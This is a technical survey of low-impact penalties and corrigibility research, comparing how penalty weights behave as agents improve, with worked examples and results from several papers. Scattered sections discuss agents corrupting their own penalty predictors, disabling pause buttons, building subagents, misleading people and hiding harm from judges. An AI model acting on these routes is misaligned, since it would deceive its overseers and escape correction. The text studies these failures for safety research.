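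Christiano's own version avoided the problem by counting only effects outside a sealed box during the next hour. The operators would destroy everything in the box except the answer, and read the answer only once the hour was over. Later consequences add nothing to the penalty, however well the AI predicts them, and that includes any harm the answer causes. He described this design as a formal way of telling the AI to stay in the box, and was skeptical that anyone could define low impact for an AI with broader tasks.

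### Which variables, and whose predictions

Long-range prediction also makes it harder to choose variables. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's argument about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth. The AI can calculate that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the variables record how much mass has moved, killing every human counts as a trivial change by comparison. An AI that couldn't predict orbits that far ahead wouldn't make this comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude, as Armstrong did from his bucket of water example, that the measure has to reflect what people care about.

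Naiff and Goel also want the agent's judgments of impact to keep matching people's as its world model changes. People's own judgments can change in a similar way. For example, someone who loses their religion may stop thinking of private blasphemy as a serious act. Naiff and Goel found hardly any research on this problem for impact measures. They suggest that people rate the impact of actions once the agent has a world model, and that designers train a separate classifier on those ratings without altering the model. The classifier may stop working well when the model next changes.

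An agent that computes its own penalty could also lower it by corrupting its predictions. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to do this is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a falsely low penalty frees the agent to pursue its goals in the real world. Armstrong and Levinstein had the same worry and would define the predictor abstractly, because if the penalty refers to the output of a particular device, the AI can replace the device.

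Another of their proposals measures impact using a fixed predictor, an ideal reasoner that examines the state of the world some decades ahead, for example 50 years. The impact is greater when the reasoner would need less of the evidence to tell, at odds of ten to one, whether the AI had ever run. The correct value stays the same when the AI improves, but the AI has to estimate what the reasoner would find, and that estimate still changes.

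### Human power as the objective

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures people's abilities instead. It gives a robot the single aim of increasing what the people around it can achieve. This aim is the robot's whole objective, not a penalty subtracted from a task reward, and the method uses no baseline or $\lambda$. The robot computes the objective from a world model it already has.

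A goal in this system is a set of states that a person might want to reach, such as all the states in which a cabinet is open. The robot predicts how a person would pursue each possible goal, without guessing which goals people have. It assumes that people act partly from habit, make mistakes, expect others to follow social norms, and prepare for the worst thing the robot has not promised to avoid. This last assumption gives the robot a reason to make promises.

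The robot then combines these predictions with its own plans to calculate $V_h(s,g)$, the probability that person $h$ would reach goal $g$ from state $s$. The person's power is

$$X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{2}, \qquad W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s)$$

$X_h$ is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably achieve, and $W_h$ expresses it in bits. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham used 2 in their experiment. With that exponent, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has $X_h = 2$, or one bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has $X_h = 4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, or zero bits.

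The robot's reward combines everyone's power, again with the values from the experiment:

$$U(s) = -\Big(\sum_h \frac{1}{X_h(s)}\Big)^{1.1}$$

If two people have one bit each, the sum is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person alone contributes 1, as much as both did before, so nothing the robot gives the other can make up for the loss. The robot maximizes the sum of its discounted future rewards "softly", meaning that it usually chooses better actions but not always the best one. This is meant to keep it from pushing any flaw in the measure to an extreme.

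Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in one small gridworld, where a locked door stood between a person and a green square. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to reach the square. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. They worked out other behaviors on paper:

- The robot labels its buttons and commits to doing what the labels promise.
- It asks for confirmation before obeying an order, twice if the person makes mistakes 10% of the time in their example.
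- It offers a person a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the person is extremely unlikely to take it, with a chance below one in a million in their example.

Some results are less welcome. In one example, the robot opens boxes of switches, some with labels that only it can read. It gives the person the switches they can read and keeps the rest, so it gains more power than the person it is helping. In another, it leads each of two people to believe falsely that the other will not cooperate, because both then cooperate and each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. With accurate beliefs, one would be certain to succeed and the other would have a 1/3 chance. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that such effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they raise people's total power. They call for independent testers to try to break the approach, and for trials with real people.

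### When the model of people is wrong or improves

They also warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of people. Their formula for the best number of options to offer a person illustrates the risk. With the exponent at 2, the number is about $e^{\beta}-1$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. Suppose the robot believes that $\beta = 3$ when it is really 2. It offers 19 options and calculates that the person has 2.4 bits of power. The person actually picks the intended option only 29% of the time and has 0.7 bits. Six options would have given them 1.1 bits.

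A more accurate model of the world can also mislead the robot. The basic equations assume that people know how the world works as well as the robot does, apart from their habits and mistakes. Suppose the robot discovers a hidden catch that opens a cabinet. It now treats the cabinet's owner as able to open it, although the owner doesn't know about the catch, so it has less reason to mention the catch. A second version of the equations lets people be unsure what state the world is in, which would help if the robot's model treats the catch as one of the things they are unsure about.

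A more detailed model could also change the measure if every state counted as a goal. Suppose a person can reliably reach any of eight states, and the model then splits each state in two according to how some dust settles. There are now 16 goals, each reachable with probability 1/2, so $X_h$ falls from 8 to 4 and the person seems to lose one bit of power. Heitzig and Potham define goals as sets of states partly for this reason. "The cabinet is open" remains one goal however the dust settles, provided the list of goals stays the same when the model changes.

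The agent's own abilities also affect the measure, because a person's power includes what the robot helps them do. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. They expect that it would usually keep the pause button working and disable the destroy button. In their example, a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and they calculate that the robot would disable both buttons only if the person could reach no more than about one goal without its help.

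That threshold looks too low. Suppose the person could reach 10 goals alone and wants the robot paused 1% of the time. Let the reward be a simplified $-1/X_h$, with a working pause button counting as one extra goal. With both buttons disabled, the reward is $-1/100 = -0.0100$ at every step. With the pause button working, it is $-1/101$ while the robot runs and $-1/11$ while it is paused, an average of $-0.0107$. The robot therefore gets more reward by disabling the button. The same is true for anyone who could reach fewer than about 49 goals alone.

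If the robot becomes more capable and its help lets the person reach 1,000 goals, the threshold rises to about 900. Someone who can reach 60 goals alone could pause the weaker robot but not the stronger one.

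## Choosing the penalty weight when the agent may improve

RR and AUP both need a penalty weight $\lambda$, which Heitzig and Potham's robot does not have. A designer usually sets $\lambda$ once, for the agent as it is at the time. If the agent then learns something that cuts the penalty for breaking a vase to a tenth of its size, the designer has to raise $\lambda$ tenfold to protect the vase as before, which also makes every other penalty ten times larger.

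### Weights found by search

For each combination of penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with eight values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300) and kept the value with the best average performance over the last 100 of 10,000 training episodes. Their performance score reflects what the designer wants, including side effects, and the agent never observes it. This is a fair way to find out whether any weight works in a gridworld, but a designer who could score every side effect could put that score into the reward and wouldn't need an impact penalty.

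A weight found this way is also tuned to what the agent knew during the search. In the ten-state room from the section on relative reachability, where a detour around the vase reduces the reward by 2, the robot that knows only the room goes around the vase if $\lambda$ is above 4. Once it has learned the 20-step repair, $\lambda$ has to be above 22, and once it has found the garden without the vase's condition, above 40. If a designer searched with the robot that knows only the room and settled on 10, the robot would break the vase after either discovery.

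Turner and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.67$ for their main comparison and varied it separately for the agent without a model. In the gridworld with the crate, small values led the agent to push the crate into the corner. At the other end, the agent never finished the level with any $\lambda$ above 1, the same limit as in Correction. Finishing takes every auxiliary value to 0, so the raw penalty is the sum of all the auxiliary values, which is also the scaling term, and the agent's net reward for finishing is

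$$1 - \lambda\cdot\frac{\text{SCALE}}{\text{SCALE}} = 1-\lambda.$$

This holds for any set of random auxiliary goals, but the limit of 1 depends on the task reward being 1. Turner and colleagues proved that a designer who multiplies the task reward by some number has to multiply $\lambda$ by the same number to keep the agent's behavior unchanged. With a reward of 50, as in the gridworlds of Krakovna and colleagues, the limit would be 50.

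The discount factor also matters, as it did for the robot ten steps from its reward. Turner and colleagues found that at low values of $\gamma$, an agent gets a substantial penalty just for walking around.

### Lowering the weight until the agent is useful

Based on these results, Turner and colleagues suggested that the designer start with a $\lambda$ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. In 2020 Turner argued from theorems in an earlier essay that lowering $\lambda$ slowly is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe if the penalty for any catastrophic plan is much larger, for example ten times larger, than the penalty for the most impactful plan the designer would accept.

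Suppose a useful plan earns a reward of 1 and has an unweighted penalty of 0.1, while a catastrophic plan earns 5 and has an unweighted penalty of 1. Doing nothing earns 0. The useful plan beats doing nothing when $\lambda$ is below 10. The catastrophic plan beats the useful one only when $5 - \lambda > 1 - 0.1\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must be below about 4.4. A designer who gradually lowers $\lambda$ from 100 sees the agent start on the useful plan just below 10, and stops there.

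The designer has to lower the penalty weight in small steps. If the agent is useful and safe only at weights between 1 and 10, a designer who tries 100, then 10, then 1 will see it do nothing at the first two weights and cause a catastrophe at the third.

The rewards matter too. If the catastrophic plan earns 20 instead of 5, it beats doing nothing at any $\lambda$ below 20, so as $\lambda$ is lowered, the agent chooses it before it would choose the useful plan. In general, the first plan the agent adopts as $\lambda$ falls is the one with the highest ratio of reward to penalty, so a tenfold gap in penalties is enough only if the catastrophic plan earns less than ten times as much as the useful one. Krakovna worries that an agent would jump straight from doing nothing to taking over the world, which would happen if the gap were too small.

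Suppose the designer has settled on $\lambda = 9$ and the agent then becomes a better planner. It finds a way to cause the same catastrophe with a penalty of only 0.2, perhaps by building a subagent. That plan is worth $5 - 9 \times 0.2 = 3.2$, against 0.1 for the useful plan, so the agent switches to it. No other weight helps, because $\lambda$ has to be below 10 to make the useful plan worthwhile and above 25 to deter the catastrophic one. Repeating the procedure after the upgrade would make things worse, because the agent would start on the catastrophe during the test, once $\lambda$ dropped below 25.

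Better planning can also widen the gap. If the agent finds a gentler way to do the useful task, with a penalty of 0.01, the useful plan appears at $\lambda = 100$ and the designer can stop lowering $\lambda$ much earlier. But an improving planner keeps its old plans and adds new ones, so the smallest penalty on any catastrophic plan can't go up unless the measure changes. Turner's condition has to hold for the plans of the strongest agent that will ever run with the chosen weight, but the designer can test only the current one.

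### Adjusting the weight after each loss

Overman and Bayati don't look for one right value. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, changes $\lambda$ while the agent is working. At each step, the agent has a few candidate actions and a task score $U(s,a)$ for each. The outside overseers also score each candidate, and the penalty adds up how far these scores $q_i(s,a)$ differ from those of the cautious default action $a_0$. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

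$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a), \qquad \Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

There is no scaling term, so the penalty doesn't shrink as the agent gains power. Overman and Bayati leave it out because they tune $\lambda$ anyway. After each action, the method observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

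The designer chooses the step size $\eta$ and the target average loss $\alpha$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps cancel the increase from one loss, which matches the target of one loss in twenty steps.

Overman and Bayati prove a bound on the average loss up to step $t$:

$$\frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\ell_k \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

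Here $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is the weight at or above which the agent always chooses the default. The proof assumes that the default never causes a loss, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the overseers score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. The bound holds even if an adversary picks the situations the agent meets.

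The size of $\bar\lambda$ determines how long the method takes to get there. For harmful actions alone, Overman and Bayati give a simpler threshold. Let $B$ be the largest amount by which any candidate's task score exceeds the default's, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest penalty on any action that causes a loss. A harmful action then beats the default by at most $B - \lambda\kappa$, so the agent never takes one when

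$$\lambda \ge \frac{B}{\kappa}.$$

The bound on the average loss also holds with $B/\kappa$ in place of $\bar\lambda$, because the proof works for any weight above which losses stop.

If $B = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, a weight of 2 is enough. If the agent becomes a better planner and finds a harmful action with a penalty of only 0.05, the weight has to rise to 20. Overseer errors can also raise the required weight. If they add up to at most $\sigma$, they can reduce $\kappa$ by up to $2\sigma$, since they can affect both the action's scores and the default's. The table starts from $\lambda_0 = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$. Its last column gives the net score, relative to the default, of a harmless action with a task gain of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.1.

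| Case, with $B = 1$ | $\kappa$ | Safe weight | Losses allowed beyond the target rate | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original planner | 0.5 | 2 | 21 | +0.3 |
| original planner, overseer errors of 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 101 | −0.5 |
| better planner | 0.05 | 20 | 201 | −1.5 |

Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 when the better planner finds its new action. The action is worth $1 - 2 \times 0.05 = 0.9$ more than the default, so the agent takes it. If the action is available at every step, the agent takes it 190 times in a row before $\lambda$ reaches 20. Overman and Bayati use a similar example, with one state and two actions, to prove that their bound can't be much tighter. A step size of 1 would reduce the number of losses to 19, but $\lambda$ would then change ten times as much after every loss and every harmless step.

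Adjusting the weight is an improvement, because a fixed weight of 2 would never stop the agent. But at a weight of 20, the agent also gives up the harmless action in the last column. And $\lambda$ falls back whenever nothing goes wrong, until the harmful action becomes attractive again. In this example the agent ends up causing a loss on about one step in twenty, which is the rate the designer asked for. The basic rule allows $\lambda$ to drop below 0, which rewards the agent for worrying the overseers. Overman and Bayati also use a version that stops at 0.

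If the overseers are separate from the agent, the agent's new knowledge doesn't change the penalty for a given action. In RR and AUP, the penalty can shift because it depends on the agent's own table of routes or values. Improvement can still change $B$, if the agent finds more rewarding actions, and $\kappa$, if it finds harmful actions that look harmless to the overseers. If the overseers can't tell a harmful action from the default at all, $\kappa$ is 0 and no weight is high enough to deter it.

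### Tests in adventure games and a seasonal gridworld

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games where players must weigh their objectives against ethical rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, scoring each available action from 0 to 10 for how much it would help in the game. Five overseers, running on the smaller Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations. The loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum, so the agent incurred no loss for violations it couldn't avoid. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

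| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| $\alpha = 0.10$ | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| $\alpha = 0.15$ | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| no penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stay close to the targets, though they run slightly above the strictest one, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the short runs. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the agent with $\alpha = 0.15$ earned as much reward as the agent with no penalty. Its violation rate was 12.7% instead of 21.5%, which is about 40% lower, though Overman and Bayati describe it as half as high. The agent lost more reward in *Pendragon Rising*, where a target of 0.10 cut violations by 73% and kept 76% of the reward. At $\alpha = 0.15$,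 the highest weight that the method reached in a run averaged 0.49 in one game and 0.71 in the other. A designer using a fixed $\lambda$ would have had to search for such values.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also counted the violations, so the judge was as capable as the player. The default was chosen using the same counts, so it was safe by definition. The player also stayed the same throughout, so the games don't show how well the method works when the agent improves.

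A gridworld in the paper's appendix is closer to that question because its danger changes over time. The agent crosses a 10 by 12 grid inhabited by eight species, and causes a loss if it steps onto an occupied square. The species multiply in summer and thin out in winter, in a 50-step cycle. The overseers are action values for eight auxiliary rewards, one per species, so the penalty is the same as AUP's without the scaling term. Overman and Bayati compared a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.2 with their own method at $\alpha = 0.225$.

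| 70-step run | Harm | Longest wait | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| summer, fixed $\lambda$ | 88 | 24 steps | 34 |
| summer, adjusted $\lambda$ | 61 | 14 steps | 24 |
| winter, fixed $\lambda$ | 19 | 33 steps | 19 |
| winter, adjusted $\lambda$ | 55 | 12 steps | 36 |

The adjusted agent did nearly three times as much harm in winter. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because the agent also moved around far more. Over runs of 1,000 steps, the two agents caused losses about equally often (22.5% of steps with the fixed weight and 22.9% with the adjusted one), but the adjusted agent earned a total reward of 70 against 62. Its loss rate also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1% against 1.3%. However, Overman and Bayati designed this gridworld to bring out the difference between the two methods. Its seasons also repeat every 50 steps, so each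 change is temporary, whereas an agent that has found a new harmful plan doesn't forget it.

### Rare catastrophes

Overman and Bayati write that their method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, for which they recommend also monitoring individual actions. On its own, the method would handle these catastrophes badly. One catastrophe in 10,000 steps is an average loss of 0.0001, far below a target of 0.05. The weight would rise by 0.095 after the catastrophe, and 19 harmless steps would bring it back down.

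A designer could start with a high weight instead. If $\lambda_0$ equals $\bar\lambda$, the bound allows only one loss beyond the target rate. The method then becomes an automatic version of Turner's procedure, lowering the weight a little after every harmless step. But even one loss is unacceptable if it is catastrophic. The designer would also need to know $\bar\lambda$ in advance, which depends on actions the agent may not have discovered yet.

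The method also needs somebody to observe the losses. Delays do limited damage, since losses observed up to 50 steps late add at most 50 to the total that the bound allows. Consistent misjudgment is worse, because if a judge underestimates every loss by up to 0.1, the true average can stay 0.1 above the target forever. An agent that learned to hide harm from the judge would produce this error. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings, true labels arrive rarely or come from a fallible judge.

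The 2026 SocioHack penalty sweep also varies a penalty weight, but it penalizes bad outcomes, not impact. Such a penalty doesn't change when the agent discovers new routes or gains new abilities. But it covers only outcomes that somebody has classed as bad, while an impact penalty is supposed to work without such a list.

### A weight from the expected time of correction

Another approach is to derive $\lambda$ from the purpose of the penalty. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a game between a person who knows the true reward function and an agent that knows only which reward functions are likely. At each step, the person tells the agent the true reward function with probability $p$, and from then on the agent pursues it as well as it can. Until then, the agent has to score reasonably well on the average of the likely reward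 functions, $\bar R$, and stay able to pursue whichever one turns out to be true.

Let $\bar V(s)$ be the agent's attainable utility in state $s$, averaged over the likely reward functions. Turner and colleagues show that the agent should maximize $(1-p)\bar R(s) + p\bar V(s)$, with its discount factor reduced to $(1-p)\gamma$. Dividing by $1-p$ and subtracting the value of the state $s^\varnothing$ that the agent would be in had it done nothing, which its own actions can't change, turns this into an impact penalty:

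$$\bar R(s) - \frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\bar V(s^\varnothing) - \bar V(s)\Big)$$

The penalty weight is $p/(1-p)$. If the designer expects to correct the agent after 100 steps, $p$ is 0.01 and the weight is about 0.01. If the designer expects to correct it after 10 steps, $p$ is 0.1 and the weight is about 0.11.

This weight depends on people's plans, so it doesn't change when the agent improves, but the quantity it multiplies does. The formula has no absolute value or cut-off at 0, so the agent gets a bonus for gaining ability. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step for its task, but could move to a more powerful position where it earns nothing and has a higher $\bar V$. With $p = 0.01$, an agent that can raise $\bar V$ by 20 would get a bonus of 0.2 per step for moving, so it stays with its task. A stronger agent that can raise $\bar V$ by 100 would get 1.01 per step, so it moves. Turner and colleagues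 note that this bonus may be a bad idea where people share the environment, because the agent may keep them from correcting it.

Their model rules this out by assuming that the time of correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. The assumption gets harder to defend as the agent becomes more capable. If people come to expect that correcting a stronger agent will take 1,000 steps instead of 100, the weight on staying correctable falls to a tenth of its value, even though most designers would want more caution.

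Turner and colleagues tested AUP against this standard in two small gridworlds, one with the crate and one with a person walking up and down. They set $\lambda = 0.01$ instead of using the formula, corrected the agents at step 10, and scored them on 1,000 randomly drawn true goals. The AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty on 78% of the goals in the crate world but only 49% in the other, and Turner and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also said that choosing the baseline, and whether to count only losses or all changes, still depends more on judgment than on established rules.

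### A strict order of goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks the agent's goals instead of trading them off. A corrigible agent lets people correct it and shut it down. Its five goals, in order, are to wait for a person's approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do the task. The agent adds them up with weights $w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_5$ that are far enough apart for the safety goals to take priority over the task whenever they conflict.

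The ratio $w_4/w_5$ between low impact and the task plays the part of $\lambda$. If the task reward always lies between $-M$ and $M$, Nayebi requires

$$w_4 > \frac{2M}{c}\,w_5,$$

where $c$ is a number between 0 and 1. For the ordering to work, $c$ can't be larger than the impact of any action that the agent should avoid. With $M = 1$, the ratio has to be above 4 if $c = 0.5$ and above 40 if $c = 0.05$. This is the same dependence as in $B/\kappa$, so a planner that finds harmful actions with a smaller measured impact again calls for a larger weight. One thing does stay fixed. Since $M$ caps the task reward, an agent can't overcome the ordering by finding ever more rewarding plans.

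Nayebi calculates impact from the agent's beliefs, since a real agent can't see the whole state of the world. For each auxiliary goal, the penalty compares the expected score under the agent's current beliefs with the expected score after the action. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is a working off-switch, and the agent wants to cut a cable that it thinks has a 2% chance of feeding the switch. The penalty is 0.02, which is so small that weights based on $c = 0.05$ may not stop the agent. Once the agent learns that the cable does feed the switch, the penalty is 1. In this example, the agent is more dangerous before it learns about the cable, because the penalty is less accurate then.

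Under this ordering, the agent asks for approval whenever it can, so the low-impact term mainly affects what it proposes. Nayebi also requires any subagent it starts to inherit the same five goals. This rule applies when the agent uses an explicit action to start another agent.

Nayebi also proves a version for agents that act over many steps and have to learn their goals approximately. Its conditions are much stricter than they look. Each of the safety margins has to be larger than

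$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,W, \qquad W = w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 + M w_5.$$

The margin for low impact is $c\,w_4 - 2M w_5$, which is less than $w_4$. Since $w_4$ is the smallest of the first four weights, it is less than $W/4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below $1/4$, which requires $\gamma$ to be below $1/9$. For such an agent, a reward two steps away is worth at most about 1% of an immediate one, so the guarantee covers only agents that barely plan ahead. Nayebi lists adjusting the weights automatically as future work, for instance by widening the gaps between them when $\gamma$ approaches 1, but no set of weights meets this condition once $\gamma$ reaches $1/9$.
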